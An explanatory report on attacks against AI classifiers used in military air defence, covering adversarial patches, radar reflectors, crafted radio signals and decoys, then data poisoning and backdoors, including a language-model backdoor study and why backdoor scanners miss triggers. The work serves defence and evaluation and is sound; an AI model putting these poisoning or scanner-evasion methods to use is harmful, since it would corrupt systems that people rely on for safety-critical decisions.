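Random guessing would score 10 per cent. Keeping everything secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, because models that learn from similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the pictures the least informed attacker trained on, to imitate an enemy with different sensors, accuracy rose only to 20 per cent. They suspected that the pictures in the collection were so alike that even an attacker who knew little could copy the model closely. An enemy with no recordings from the defender's radar would probably do worse.

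They tried two defences. The first was to keep spare models and swap one in if the enemy stole the model in use. This meant dividing the training data, which made each model weaker. Three models trained on a third of the data each had only 10 to 12 per cent accuracy against the least informed attacker, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it. The second defence scrambled the pixels in a way the enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 20 per cent, because this type of network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

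In the second experiment, the team attached printed patches to a Jeep in the desert, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors they tested. Patches inserted digitally into stored images had cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches interfered at low altitude, where they made a detector register the Jeep as two objects, but above about 100 feet the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which a military aircraft might watch.

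These detectors were not ideal for the test, because none had a category for Jeeps and one often took the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The team also calculated that a patch that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would still let the detector recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to keep a track. That assumes each frame is an independent trial, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. Still, the attacker has to defeat a track, which is harder than fooling the detector in a single image.

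The third experiment used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground. Zhang and colleagues simulated the echo of a corner reflector, a cheap set of metal plates arranged to reflect radar energy back to its source, and added it to stored images of military vehicles. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and identifies vehicles. The score fell from 57 to 32 per cent when a reflector was placed on each vehicle, but did not change when reflectors were placed at random in the scene. Retraining the detector on images that contained reflectors raised the score to 56 per cent. The team thought reflectors were a poor way to hide anything, since a bright spot attracts attention. They added that a transmitter able to insert false objects into a radar picture would also fool human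 analysts, so an enemy who had one would not need to attack the AI specifically.

They also attacked software that identifies speakers in intercepted Mandarin. It was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent when they added a crafted, almost inaudible noise. Plain static reduced this to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The crafted noise came from a method designed to mislead transcription software, not software that identifies speakers, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that crude methods work better than crafted ones.

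Zhang and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about combining sensors. A printed patch does not fool a radar, so an enemy who has to deceive several kinds of sensor at once faces a much harder task. They warned that a simple majority vote may still fail, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the history of her movement, which left it too little information to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the track whatever the current label is. This is also good advice for air defence, where a label that flickers between "bird" and "drone" should never erase the record of where the object has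 been.

The study's conclusion applies only partly to air defence. It deals with hiding objects on the ground from surveillance, where the searcher can look again the next day, whereas an air defence crew may have only minutes. The RAND team was reassured by how easily a defender can retrain a model after discovering an attack, but a raid may need the deception to work only once. Distance protected the observer in the desert, but a drone heading for a missile battery shortens that distance as it approaches, although the battery may already have been tracking it for some time.

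The study's most important omission is decoys, which the team left for later work, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. A false alarm in their scenario wastes an analyst's attention, but in air defence it can waste an interceptor. An enemy who uses decoys to exhaust the interceptors no longer needs to avoid detection.

### Outdoor and laboratory tests since then

RAND's ceiling of 100 feet (about 30 metres) does not always hold. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns over a metre long on the roofs of real cars and filmed them outdoors, from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60. The detector's confidence that the object was a car fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value in the street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in the car park.

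The digital tests did not reliably show which layout would work best outdoors. On stored images, strips laid around the car were the most effective, reducing the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent. On sunlit parked cars outdoors, the strips left 43 to 75 per cent of the detector's confidence intact, while roof patterns left only 25 to 29 per cent.

The attackers in this test knew everything about the detector. They compared patterned cars with bare ones, so part of the drop may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the calculated pattern cut it to 6 per cent. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against object detectors would have occurred with any object of that size. Many published success rates come from tests that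 don't control for this effect, which makes them hard to interpret.

Tests on scale models have produced conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues printed a roof pattern, stuck it to two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the heights in their simulation. The pattern failed in all 21 trials. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model fooled detectors in 66 to 73 per cent of tests, depending on the type of detector. Covering most of a vehicle gives an attacker far more surface to pattern than one panel on the roof. Neither result provides much evidence about a drone seen by radar.

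The most impressive physical attack used radio. Some anti-drone systems listen for the signals a drone exchanges with its operator, turn them into a picture of frequency against time, and run an image detector on it. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues broadcast a crafted signal alongside the transmissions of a commercial quadcopter. They had calculated the signal using substitute models that had the same designs as the five target detectors but were trained on different recordings. The detectors missed at least 87 per cent of the quadcopter's signals in fourteen of fifteen tests and 71.5 per cent in the other, compared with at most 10 per cent without the attack. The detectors still picked up most signals from three other drones nearby. In the digital version of the test, ordinary random noise had almost no effect.

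This shows that a crafted signal can survive transmission through the air and work on a model the attacker has never seen. But the drones sat idle in an office, three to seven metres from the antenna, on a channel fixed in advance. Gazit and colleagues published broadcast results for only one type of drone, and the digital attack had worked very unevenly on the others. A military drone can also avoid this kind of detector without any machine learning, by flying a programmed route in radio silence.

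### Radar results that have not left the computer

The most ambitious work on physical attacks targets radar images, but according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a real imaging radar. The paper contributes a better simulation. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. *SAIPAS* drops that assumption and searches for arrangements of corner reflectors around a vehicle that would cause a wrong label from any direction.

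Four reflectors in a calculated arrangement fooled the classifier 69.1 per cent of the time. When the team placed and pointed them randomly, while still covering every direction, the rate was 7.4 per cent. This is the right control, and it gives strong evidence that the arrangement exploits the model and does more than add clutter. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 per cent, and with full knowledge of the viewing angle, a single reflector achieved up to 99.2 per cent. RAND's retraining result offers limited reassurance here, because the retrained detector had to cope with a reflector in one predictable place.

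The simulation leaves out radar shadows and the echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. It also assumes the reflectors are placed exactly, and someone has to set them up again if the vehicle moves. The method might suit an enemy hiding a parked launcher. A drone in flight would have to carry its reflectors, which would add weight and drag, and its angle to the radar would keep changing as it approached.

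Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, worked entirely on stored radar images of military vehicles. Their method slightly warps each image, mostly in the background, because these classifiers often rely more on the ground around a vehicle than on the vehicle itself. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time on average across eight networks, all of which scored above 96 per cent on unaltered images. The team concedes that producing such a distortion physically "remains challenging". Their result is better read as a warning that a classifier that relies on the background may fail when a vehicle parks on different ground, even without an attacker.

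Micro-Doppler classifiers are closer to everyday drone defence. They use the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo, which can distinguish spinning rotors from flapping wings. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, tested two networks on 1,752 radar recordings of people walking, falling, sitting down and so on. The networks were 86 and 89 per cent accurate, but a digital white-box attack reduced both to zero. Shifting the recordings in time by a fraction of a second, which could happen by accident in any real system, lowered each network's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points.

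The recordings came from a real radar, but the attack took place only on a computer, and the radar targets were people. A physical attack would have to alter the motion of the rotors or add a false echo at the right moment, and the study included neither. It does show that micro-Doppler data are not inherently immune to such attacks. Attacks calculated on one network also cut the other's accuracy to about 40 per cent, so an enemy with similar recordings would not necessarily need the defender's model.

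*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, examines attacks on models that help protect a radar by identifying the type of jamming it faces. A mistake can lead the radar to misidentify a target or lose its track. The researchers work mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, so at least one military university is researching such attacks. They calculated small additions to jamming signals that would make a model name the wrong type. They then tested additions designed on one network against another, in all 72 pairings of nine networks, and succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. Designing the additions to withstand simulated delays, noise and phase shifts made them more robust and also more successful against unfamiliar models.

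They also report that the attack still worked 100 per cent of the time under simulated delays and phase shifts. They tested only signals that had already fooled the model, so this figure doesn't show how often the attack succeeds overall. In one example, the false targets remained at full strength after matched filtering, but the average background power rose by 5.8 decibels, or nearly fourfold. The team considers this too small to trigger an alarm, but a defender might well learn to look for it.

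Xing and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulation, not on radio hardware, and their simulation omits reflections from terrain and some effects of fast movement. Calculating each signal took 0.8 seconds, but they say a real engagement demands a response within microseconds. Their simulated attacker also knows the format of the model's input, which a real enemy might have to discover.

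### Decoys in Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has mixed cheap decoy drones into its raids on Ukraine, a less subtle method than the signals researchers are working on. The best known is the Gerbera, a foam and plywood aircraft shaped like the larger Geran. Some of these drones carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo. The decoys deceive crews and older software as well as trained models, so retraining a model does not stop the deception.

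This supports Raff's argument that an enemy will choose the cheapest reliable method. It also shows why a defender would want a classifier that can pick out decoys, since it saves interceptors. Suppose 40 of the 100 drones in a raid are decoys and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of the decoys. The crew wastes four interceptors. If a crafted signal cuts the recognition rate to 50 per cent, the crew wastes twenty. The extra sixteen would cost up to $1.6 million at the price Helsing quotes for Contra, and having sixteen fewer interceptors left might matter more than the cost.

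Mistaking an armed drone for a decoy is worse than the opposite error. Once a crew trusts the software enough to let supposed decoys fly on, the enemy gains by making armed drones look like decoys. If the classifier mislabels one in ten of the 60 armed drones, the crew will let six through without firing. The enemy may be able to cause this error without a crafted signal, by giving both types the same shape, speed and reflector, or by arming a few of the decoys. Crafted signals and ordinary decoys therefore work well together. RAND's verdict on hiding objects can't settle the question for air defence, because tests of whether an attack can hide an object don't measure whether it can get an armed drone labelled as a decoy.

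### Training against attacks and checking the physics

The main defence inside the model is adversarial training. Engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answer for each altered example. In the notation used earlier, they look for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) · Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step finds the worst permitted change to each example, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. *SORA* (2026) describes a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on clean examples and adds a penalty when the model's answer changes under attack. Engineers can raise the penalty for more protection or lower it for better accuracy on clean examples.

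Czerkawski and colleagues measured the trade-off on their radar recordings and also tried a different form of input. Their ordinary classifiers used data showing how the target's speeds changed over time. The alternative, a cadence-velocity diagram, records how often each speed recurs and discards the exact timing.

| Network and input | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
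| A, speed over time | Ordinary | 86% | 0% |
| A, speed over time | Adversarial | 79% | 20% |
| B, speed over time | Ordinary | 89% | 0% |
| B, speed over time | Adversarial | 84% | 40% |
| A, cadence-velocity | Ordinary | 88% | 58% |
| A, cadence-velocity | Adversarial | 87% | 81% |
| B, cadence-velocity | Ordinary | 85% | 27% |
| B, cadence-velocity | Adversarial | 87% | 80% |

Changing the input alone helped network A more than adversarial training alone did, but it helped network B less. With both measures, each network was at least 80 per cent accurate under this attack and lost at most 2 percentage points on clean recordings. Discarding the timing removed detail that the networks had relied on and that an attacker could exploit. Rotors and wings also produce repeating patterns, so the idea may suit drone defence, but it would need testing on recordings of drones and birds.

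Raff's method can be used to estimate how common attacks must be for adversarial training to be worthwhile. For network B with the original input, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on clean recordings and raises it by 40 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, that trade is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 11 per cent of inputs. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 1.2 per cent. When adversarial training is combined with the cadence-velocity input, the threshold is about 2.4 per cent even if all errors are equally harmful. A defender who combines the two therefore has much less need to guess how often the enemy will attack.

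Adversarial training works best against the kind of attack the engineers expected. When Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested it on one of their networks, it cut the success rate of a standard attack, which makes small changes to the pixels, from 79 to 48 per cent. The success rate of their own attack, which warps the image, fell only from 82 to 63 per cent, probably because the training had prepared the model for altered pixels and not for a warped image. An enemy who knew how the defender trained the model would look for a type of change that the training left out.

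Adversarial training also has practical drawbacks. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on recognising targets in radar images, it often requires larger networks, which take more computing power each time they run. That is awkward for a radar truck or a missile. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) indicates, in a comparison of defences for ordinary photographs, that keeping good accuracy on clean images often takes millions of extra training examples. Military radar recordings are much harder to collect in such numbers than photographs.

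A physics check, like the rule that nothing faster than a bird may be labelled a bird, runs outside the model and tests whether the label fits the system's other data on the object. An object whose label changes from helicopter to bird and back, for instance, is suspect. An attacker then has to produce a signal that fools the classifier while keeping the object's speed, height and echo strength believable for the false label. A fast jet-powered drone would be hard to pass off as a bird. A slow drone near the ground would be easier to disguise, and a decoy built to fly like the object it imitates will pass every check of this kind.

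Figures on how many attacks such checks stop are hard to find, but RAND's audio work provides limited evidence. Zhang and colleagues plotted the statistical properties of their altered voice recordings. Recordings with static, reduced volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups that a defender could spot, but the crafted recordings were much harder to tell from the originals. Simple statistical checks may therefore catch crude interference but miss the crafted attacks that worry Comiter most. Checks on motion are more promising, because a signal that misleads the classifier does not by itself change the drone's speed.

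### A trial that would settle the question

The evidence lacks a test with real drones, a real air defence radar and a classifier that the attackers did not build. Each drone would fly the same routes in four configurations: bare, with reflectors or a transmitter in a random arrangement, with the same equipment in a calculated arrangement, and with a conventional jammer or decoy of similar cost. Comparing the calculated and random arrangements, as Lemeire and colleagues did in simulation, would separate the effect of the model's weakness from the effect of simply adding the equipment. The flights with a jammer or decoy would show whether an enemy would have reason to choose the calculated arrangement over conventional methods.

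Flights should cover different ranges, angles and weather, and the crew should not know which form is coming. The organisers should give some attackers the model and others only what an enemy could plausibly collect. They should score whole engagements, counting both the armed drones the crew lets through and the interceptors it fires at decoys. After each round, the defender should retrain the classifier and the attackers should try again, to show whether a weakness can be fixed quickly or keeps coming back.

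The number of flights matters more than the number of images. Shrestha and colleagues had no successes in 21 trials, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level this rules out only a true success rate above 13.3 per cent, so it is consistent with the 12.1 per cent their simulation had predicted. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent would take 59 independent flights without a success, and ruling out one above 1 per cent would take 299. Thousands of radar returns from one flight can't replace separate flights, because they all share the same weather, route and equipment.

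If the calculated arrangement did no better than the random one, a defence ministry could reasonably spend its money on jamming and decoys first. If it outperformed the jammer, and still did so after the defender retrained the classifier, the ministry would have good reason not to use that classifier in decisions to fire.

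## Can an attacker corrupt the training data or the model?

If an enemy corrupts the training data, the developers unknowingly train the classifier to make mistakes, so the enemy doesn't have to search for a signal that happens to fool it. Experiments leave little doubt that this works once the training data contains enough false examples. It is less clear how an enemy would get them there.

### Lowering accuracy and planting a backdoor

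An attacker may also poison the training set to make the model worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor, for instance by mislabelling examples throughout the set.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They trained three simple types of classifier on 8,000 pictures from each collection, after corrupting 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them, and tested the classifiers on 2,000 clean pictures. In the first attack, they gave randomly chosen pictures a wrong label. In the second, they added a small white square to the corner of each chosen picture and labelled the picture as a zero (or, for clothing, as the first category). The table gives the results on digits for two of the classifiers: logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels, and a random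 forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

| Classifier | Share poisoned | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 90.1% | 90.1% | – |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Random forest | None | 94.8% | 94.8% | – |
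| Random forest | 5% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Random forest | 10% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 20% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Random wrong labels are a fairly weak attack. They lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by at most 7 percentage points, and barely affected the random forest even when one label in five was false. The backdoor worked almost every time at every poisoning rate, and an ordinary test would not have revealed it. With 5 per cent of its training pictures poisoned, the random forest classified one more clean test picture correctly than it did without poisoning.

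An ordinary test misses the backdoor because the test pictures contain no triggers. A backdoored model has learned two tasks at once. In the notation used earlier, with t for the trigger and z for the label the attacker wants, training has made this sum small:

average of L(f_θ(x), y) on clean examples + λ · average of L(f_θ(x + t), z) on triggered ones

The number λ reflects the weight of the poisoned examples. A clean test measures only the first part. Suppose a share u of the test examples carry the trigger, the model is right on a share A of the others, and the trigger works with probability s. The measured accuracy is then about (1 − u)A + u(1 − s). When u is zero, s disappears from the result, so the model gets the same score whether the backdoor always works or never does. Even if 1 per cent of the test examples carried the trigger, a backdoor that always worked would lower the score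 of a 95 per cent accurate model by less than one point, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance.

Testing can also mislead developers. They often hold back a random part of a data collection for testing, and if the collection is poisoned, that part also contains triggered examples with the attacker's labels. The test then counts the attacker's intended response to the trigger as correct.

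Khan and Abusaqer's experiment was very different from an attack on an air defence radar. It used no radar data and no neural networks. Its trigger also had an unusual advantage because the corners of a digit image are nearly always black, so a classifier can give a white corner great weight without becoming less accurate on normal images. Radar returns have noise everywhere and no such empty space. The experiment also can't show the smallest amount of poisoned data an attacker would need, since the attack succeeded even at the lowest rate tested.

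### Backdoors in radio and radar

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) is closer to military sensing. It describes a simulated attack on a neural network that recognises modulation, the way a radio signal encodes data. The attacker alters some signals before sending them so that the transmitter's own amplifier distorts them, and this distortion serves as the backdoor's trigger. The receiver records the distortion as part of the signal, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the computer that stores the recordings.

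The backdoor worked about 95 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the training signals were poisoned. Two earlier attacks that edited the stored data had to poison 12 and 15 per cent of the signals to get the same result. The success rate stayed above 92 per cent over a wide range of noise levels, and accuracy on normal signals stayed within about 2 percentage points of the clean model's.

However, the simulated attacker also changes the labels of the distorted signals, which nobody can do by transmitting. Someone would still have to corrupt the labelling or supply recordings that were already labelled. The study was also entirely simulated, and radar differs from radio reception because it classifies echoes of its own pulses. An enemy can add to an echo but does not create the whole signal. The better comparison in air defence is a receiver that listens for drones' radio links, like those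 that Gazit's team attacked.

The best evidence that a physical object can act as a trigger for a radar is in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025). They built a radar system in a dormitory hallway that recognises six hand movements, such as pushing and pulling. Their attacker contributes a small share of the training examples and has no other access to the system. The trigger is a piece of metal about the size of a smartphone, which a person can wear under clothing. They report a high success rate, and the metal changed the radar picture so little that a human observer would hardly notice. But the system covered only a few metres and learned from three people, and a drone's echo at air defence ranges contains far less detail.

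Radar noise may also help the attacker. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their recordings. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a central server. This might appeal to allies who don't want to share secret recordings, but the server cannot inspect the data each partner used. Radar images are full of speckle, a grainy pattern caused by the way echoes combine, and Hou and colleagues explain that a trigger can hide in it. Defences designed for photographs also tend to mistake honest partners' speckle for tampering. Hou and colleagues' defence models the speckle, and in their tests it let fewer backdoors through than existing methods and kept better accuracy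 on clean images.

In all four studies, the attacker controls some of the labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) describes this control as the normal requirement for backdoors with physical triggers, and investigates whether subtle changes to correctly labelled images could replace it. The answer matters in air defence because an enemy can influence what a radar records far more easily than how an analyst labels the recording.

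### Who could tamper with military training data

Most militaries don't describe where their training data comes from, but Ukraine has published a good deal. In January 2026 it announced Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment in which companies train models to detect and intercept drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026). More than 100 companies now have access. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* explains that soldiers collect the data, which includes pictures and thermal images of Shahed-type drones, and that developers must pass a security check before using it. The published description covers cameras and thermal sensors rather than radar, but the security problem is much the same.

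The people best placed to corrupt training data are those who collect the recordings, label them or run the database. Developers who use the data may not be able to change it. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) identifies three ways to corrupt the labels in a radar data set: the people who record and label the signals can mislabel them, outside suppliers can deliver mislabelled data, and a contractor hired to train the model can alter the data before training. The first and third require an insider or a compromised contractor.

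Data from outside sources is easier for an attacker to reach. Ukrainian developers of drone software can draw on data from their own battlefield operations, the defence ministry and social media, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An enemy can post a video on social media without access to the developers' systems, although someone still has to select and label it before it is used for training.

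Many large public image collections are lists of web addresses, and when the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and replace the picture. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and allied partners, estimates that an attacker can often buy enough of a data set to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. This is a realistic danger for a model trained on camera images. Radar collections are smaller, and developers usually download them whole from a university or laboratory, so an attacker would have to break into the host or publish a poisoned collection.

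Scarcity pushes developers towards these outside sources and towards pretrained models. Someone else has trained these models on a large general dataset, and the developer adapts them with a smaller one. A backdoor in the original model can survive the adaptation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers demonstrated this on models that recognise traffic signs, in one of the first backdoor studies. The report sums up a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2019. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the data used to train them. An attacker doesn't need access to a military network to supply a backdoored model, as long as the customer trusts the supplier.

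Simulated data, such as Lincoln Laboratory's artificial radar signatures, comes from neither the enemy nor the internet. To corrupt it, an attacker would need to alter the simulation software or its output, which would probably require an insider or a break-in.

The last source is the enemy's own behaviour. Comiter warned that an adversary could change how it behaves while the defender collects data. This lets the enemy influence the recordings without access to the defender's network, but not necessarily the labels. An analyst who examines the wreckage will label an armed drone correctly however oddly it behaved. The danger is greater when software assigns labels automatically from speed or flight path, because the enemy can influence the label by changing how the drone flies.

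INSS and Raff's team disagree about poisoning largely because they have different sources of data and models in mind. If a military records, labels and stores its own data, the main threats are insiders and break-ins, so Raff's preference for ordinary security measures is sensible. If it builds on outside models and data, people it has never vetted could poison them, so INSS has good reason for concern.

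### No public case so far

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Most of the publicly disclosed cases they reviewed were academic demonstrations or simple attempts, and scans of models in public repositories had not found a coordinated attack on a widely used system. There also appears to be no public case of a poisoned military model, though an army that found one would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

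Attackers have uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code to public repositories, and spammers have tried to change what Gmail's filter classifies as spam. Chinese media reported that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. None of these incidents involved a hidden trigger, but the ByteDance case suggests that a junior employee might do a lot of damage.

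### Why adding clean data may not help

If only a few training examples are poisoned, the NSA's guidance recommends adding clean ones to "outnumber" them, so that the model forgets the poisoned examples. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can have the opposite effect.

One of their experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, all correctly labelled and without the patch. After training, they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network called 9.8 per cent of these a 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of clean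 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced it to 6.2 per cent.

In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either the patch or the digit could be the reason for the label 7. Clean pictures of the same digits without the patch rule out the digit, so the model learns the rule "patch means 7" and applies it much more widely.

Clarke and colleagues also propose a simple formula for this. Let M be the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and k how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the false behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is then

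1 / (1 + c/M + c/(a + kN))

With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated data leaves it unchanged. Their experiments with a language model followed a similar pattern. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make the model answer in German whenever a certain name appeared had no effect. When 100,000 clean examples were added, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time.

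In air defence, the equivalent would be a contractor who delivers poisoned recordings of certain drones, which the army then mixes with its own clean recordings of the same drones. The contrast between the two sets could teach the model to rely on the trigger, so an engineer who checked the contractor's package by training a model on it alone might see little wrong.

In the digit experiment, the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without clean data, so the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new categories. An auditor who knew the trigger could have found that backdoor in the contractor's package. Apart from that network, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models. When the share of poison was very low, adding still more clean data weakened the effect again. Dilution may therefore help in some cases, but a defender who doesn't know the amount or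 kind of poison can't tell which case applies.

### How many samples an auditor has to check

Inspecting a random sample is the most direct way to look for poison. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and an auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who checks 300 examples has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one if 1 per cent of the collection is poisoned, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent is. At the lower rate, the auditor would have to check 2,995 examples to have a 95 per cent chance.

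Both 2026 experiments on poisoning rates, Khan's and Salmi's, poisoned at least 5 per cent of the data. At that rate, checking 59 examples would give an auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one, so a competent audit should catch such an attack. A cautious attacker would poison less. Reese and colleagues mention attacks in other fields that succeeded with 0.005 per cent of the data, and an auditor would have to check about 60,000 examples to have the same chance of finding one of those. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of language models in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough, however much clean data there was. If radar classifiers behaved the same way, adding clean data would make the poison harder to find but no less effective.

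All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned example they check. If the auditor recognises only a share r of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. An auditor who recognises one in ten has a 26 per cent chance at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the same as a perfect auditor has at 0.1 per cent. If the poisoned examples look entirely normal and their labels are correct, r is zero and checking more examples does not help.

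Mislabelled radar returns are harder to spot than mislabelled pictures of numbers, because few people can tell a drone from a bird by its radar return. An auditor needs independent evidence, such as video of the same object, a flight log or a report on the wreckage. Keeping that evidence with each recording would help an audit more than hiring extra inspectors. Checking each supplier's data separately would also help, since poisoned data that makes up 0.1 per cent of the whole collection could be 5 per cent of one contractor's delivery.

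### Signatures, scanners and retraining

Records of origin and digital signatures protect data after someone has vouched for it. The NSA's guidance recommends logging every change in a record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and having the person who makes each revision sign it. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developers stop and audit the data. The guidance also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, which would expose a picture replaced at an expired web address.

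Signing each training example should stop an intruder from editing stored recordings undetected, and it lets investigators identify which examples to remove if a supplier turns out to be dishonest. But a signature proves only who approved an example and that nobody has changed it since. A corrupt analyst can sign a false label, and a recording of a flight staged by an enemy will enter the archive with a valid signature.

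If the data can't be trusted or inspected, a buyer can scan the finished model for backdoors. The TrojAI programme settled on two main methods. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast, and works best on small models when the scanner has clean and backdoored example models to compare. This may suit air defence, because a radar classifier is far smaller than a modern language model. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that forces a particular answer. It takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's trials.

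Neither method carries over easily from one kind of data to another, and the programme's main trials involved images, text, game-like tasks and cybersecurity rather than radar. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models often pick up accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors and cause false alarms. Real backdoors are presumably rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most alarms false. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of clean models, only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

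Salmi and Bogucka tried three standard detectors on their radio classifier, and all three failed. The first looked for a label that an unusually small change could force. It raises an alarm when a label scores above 2, but none scored higher than 1.13. The second disturbed the signals to check whether the model's answers stayed suspiciously consistent, and found almost no difference between clean and triggered signals. The third looked for separate groups in the network's internal activity and found no clear division. The trigger resembled the distortion that amplifiers normally produce. The tests covered only one simulated attack, but they are a good reason for buyers not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee.

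Retraining a poisoned model is cheaper than replacing it. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that further training on trusted clean data could greatly weaken a backdoor, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had planted it. The clean examples come after the poisoned training, not alongside it as in the dilution that Clarke's team studied. But Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that no trace of the backdoor remains. If the military has enough data with a known history, training a new model on it is safer for a classifier that influences decisions to fire.

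A battery that retrains on its own recordings, like the system in Volkov's simulation, could quarantine new recordings until someone has confirmed their labels from other evidence. It could also compare each new model with the previous one before using it. These checks slow adaptation, which is a problem when drones change every few months.

### A test of access

A trial that gave each attacking team the access one real person would have would be more useful than another demonstration that a poisoned model misbehaves. That person could be an analyst who labels recordings, a contractor who supplies them, a programmer who works on the simulator, or an enemy who can only fly aircraft past the radar. The teams would choose how much data to poison, and the defenders would apply their usual audits, signatures and scans without knowing which data sets were clean. Each side would then fly real drones,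 with and without the trigger, against the trained classifier.

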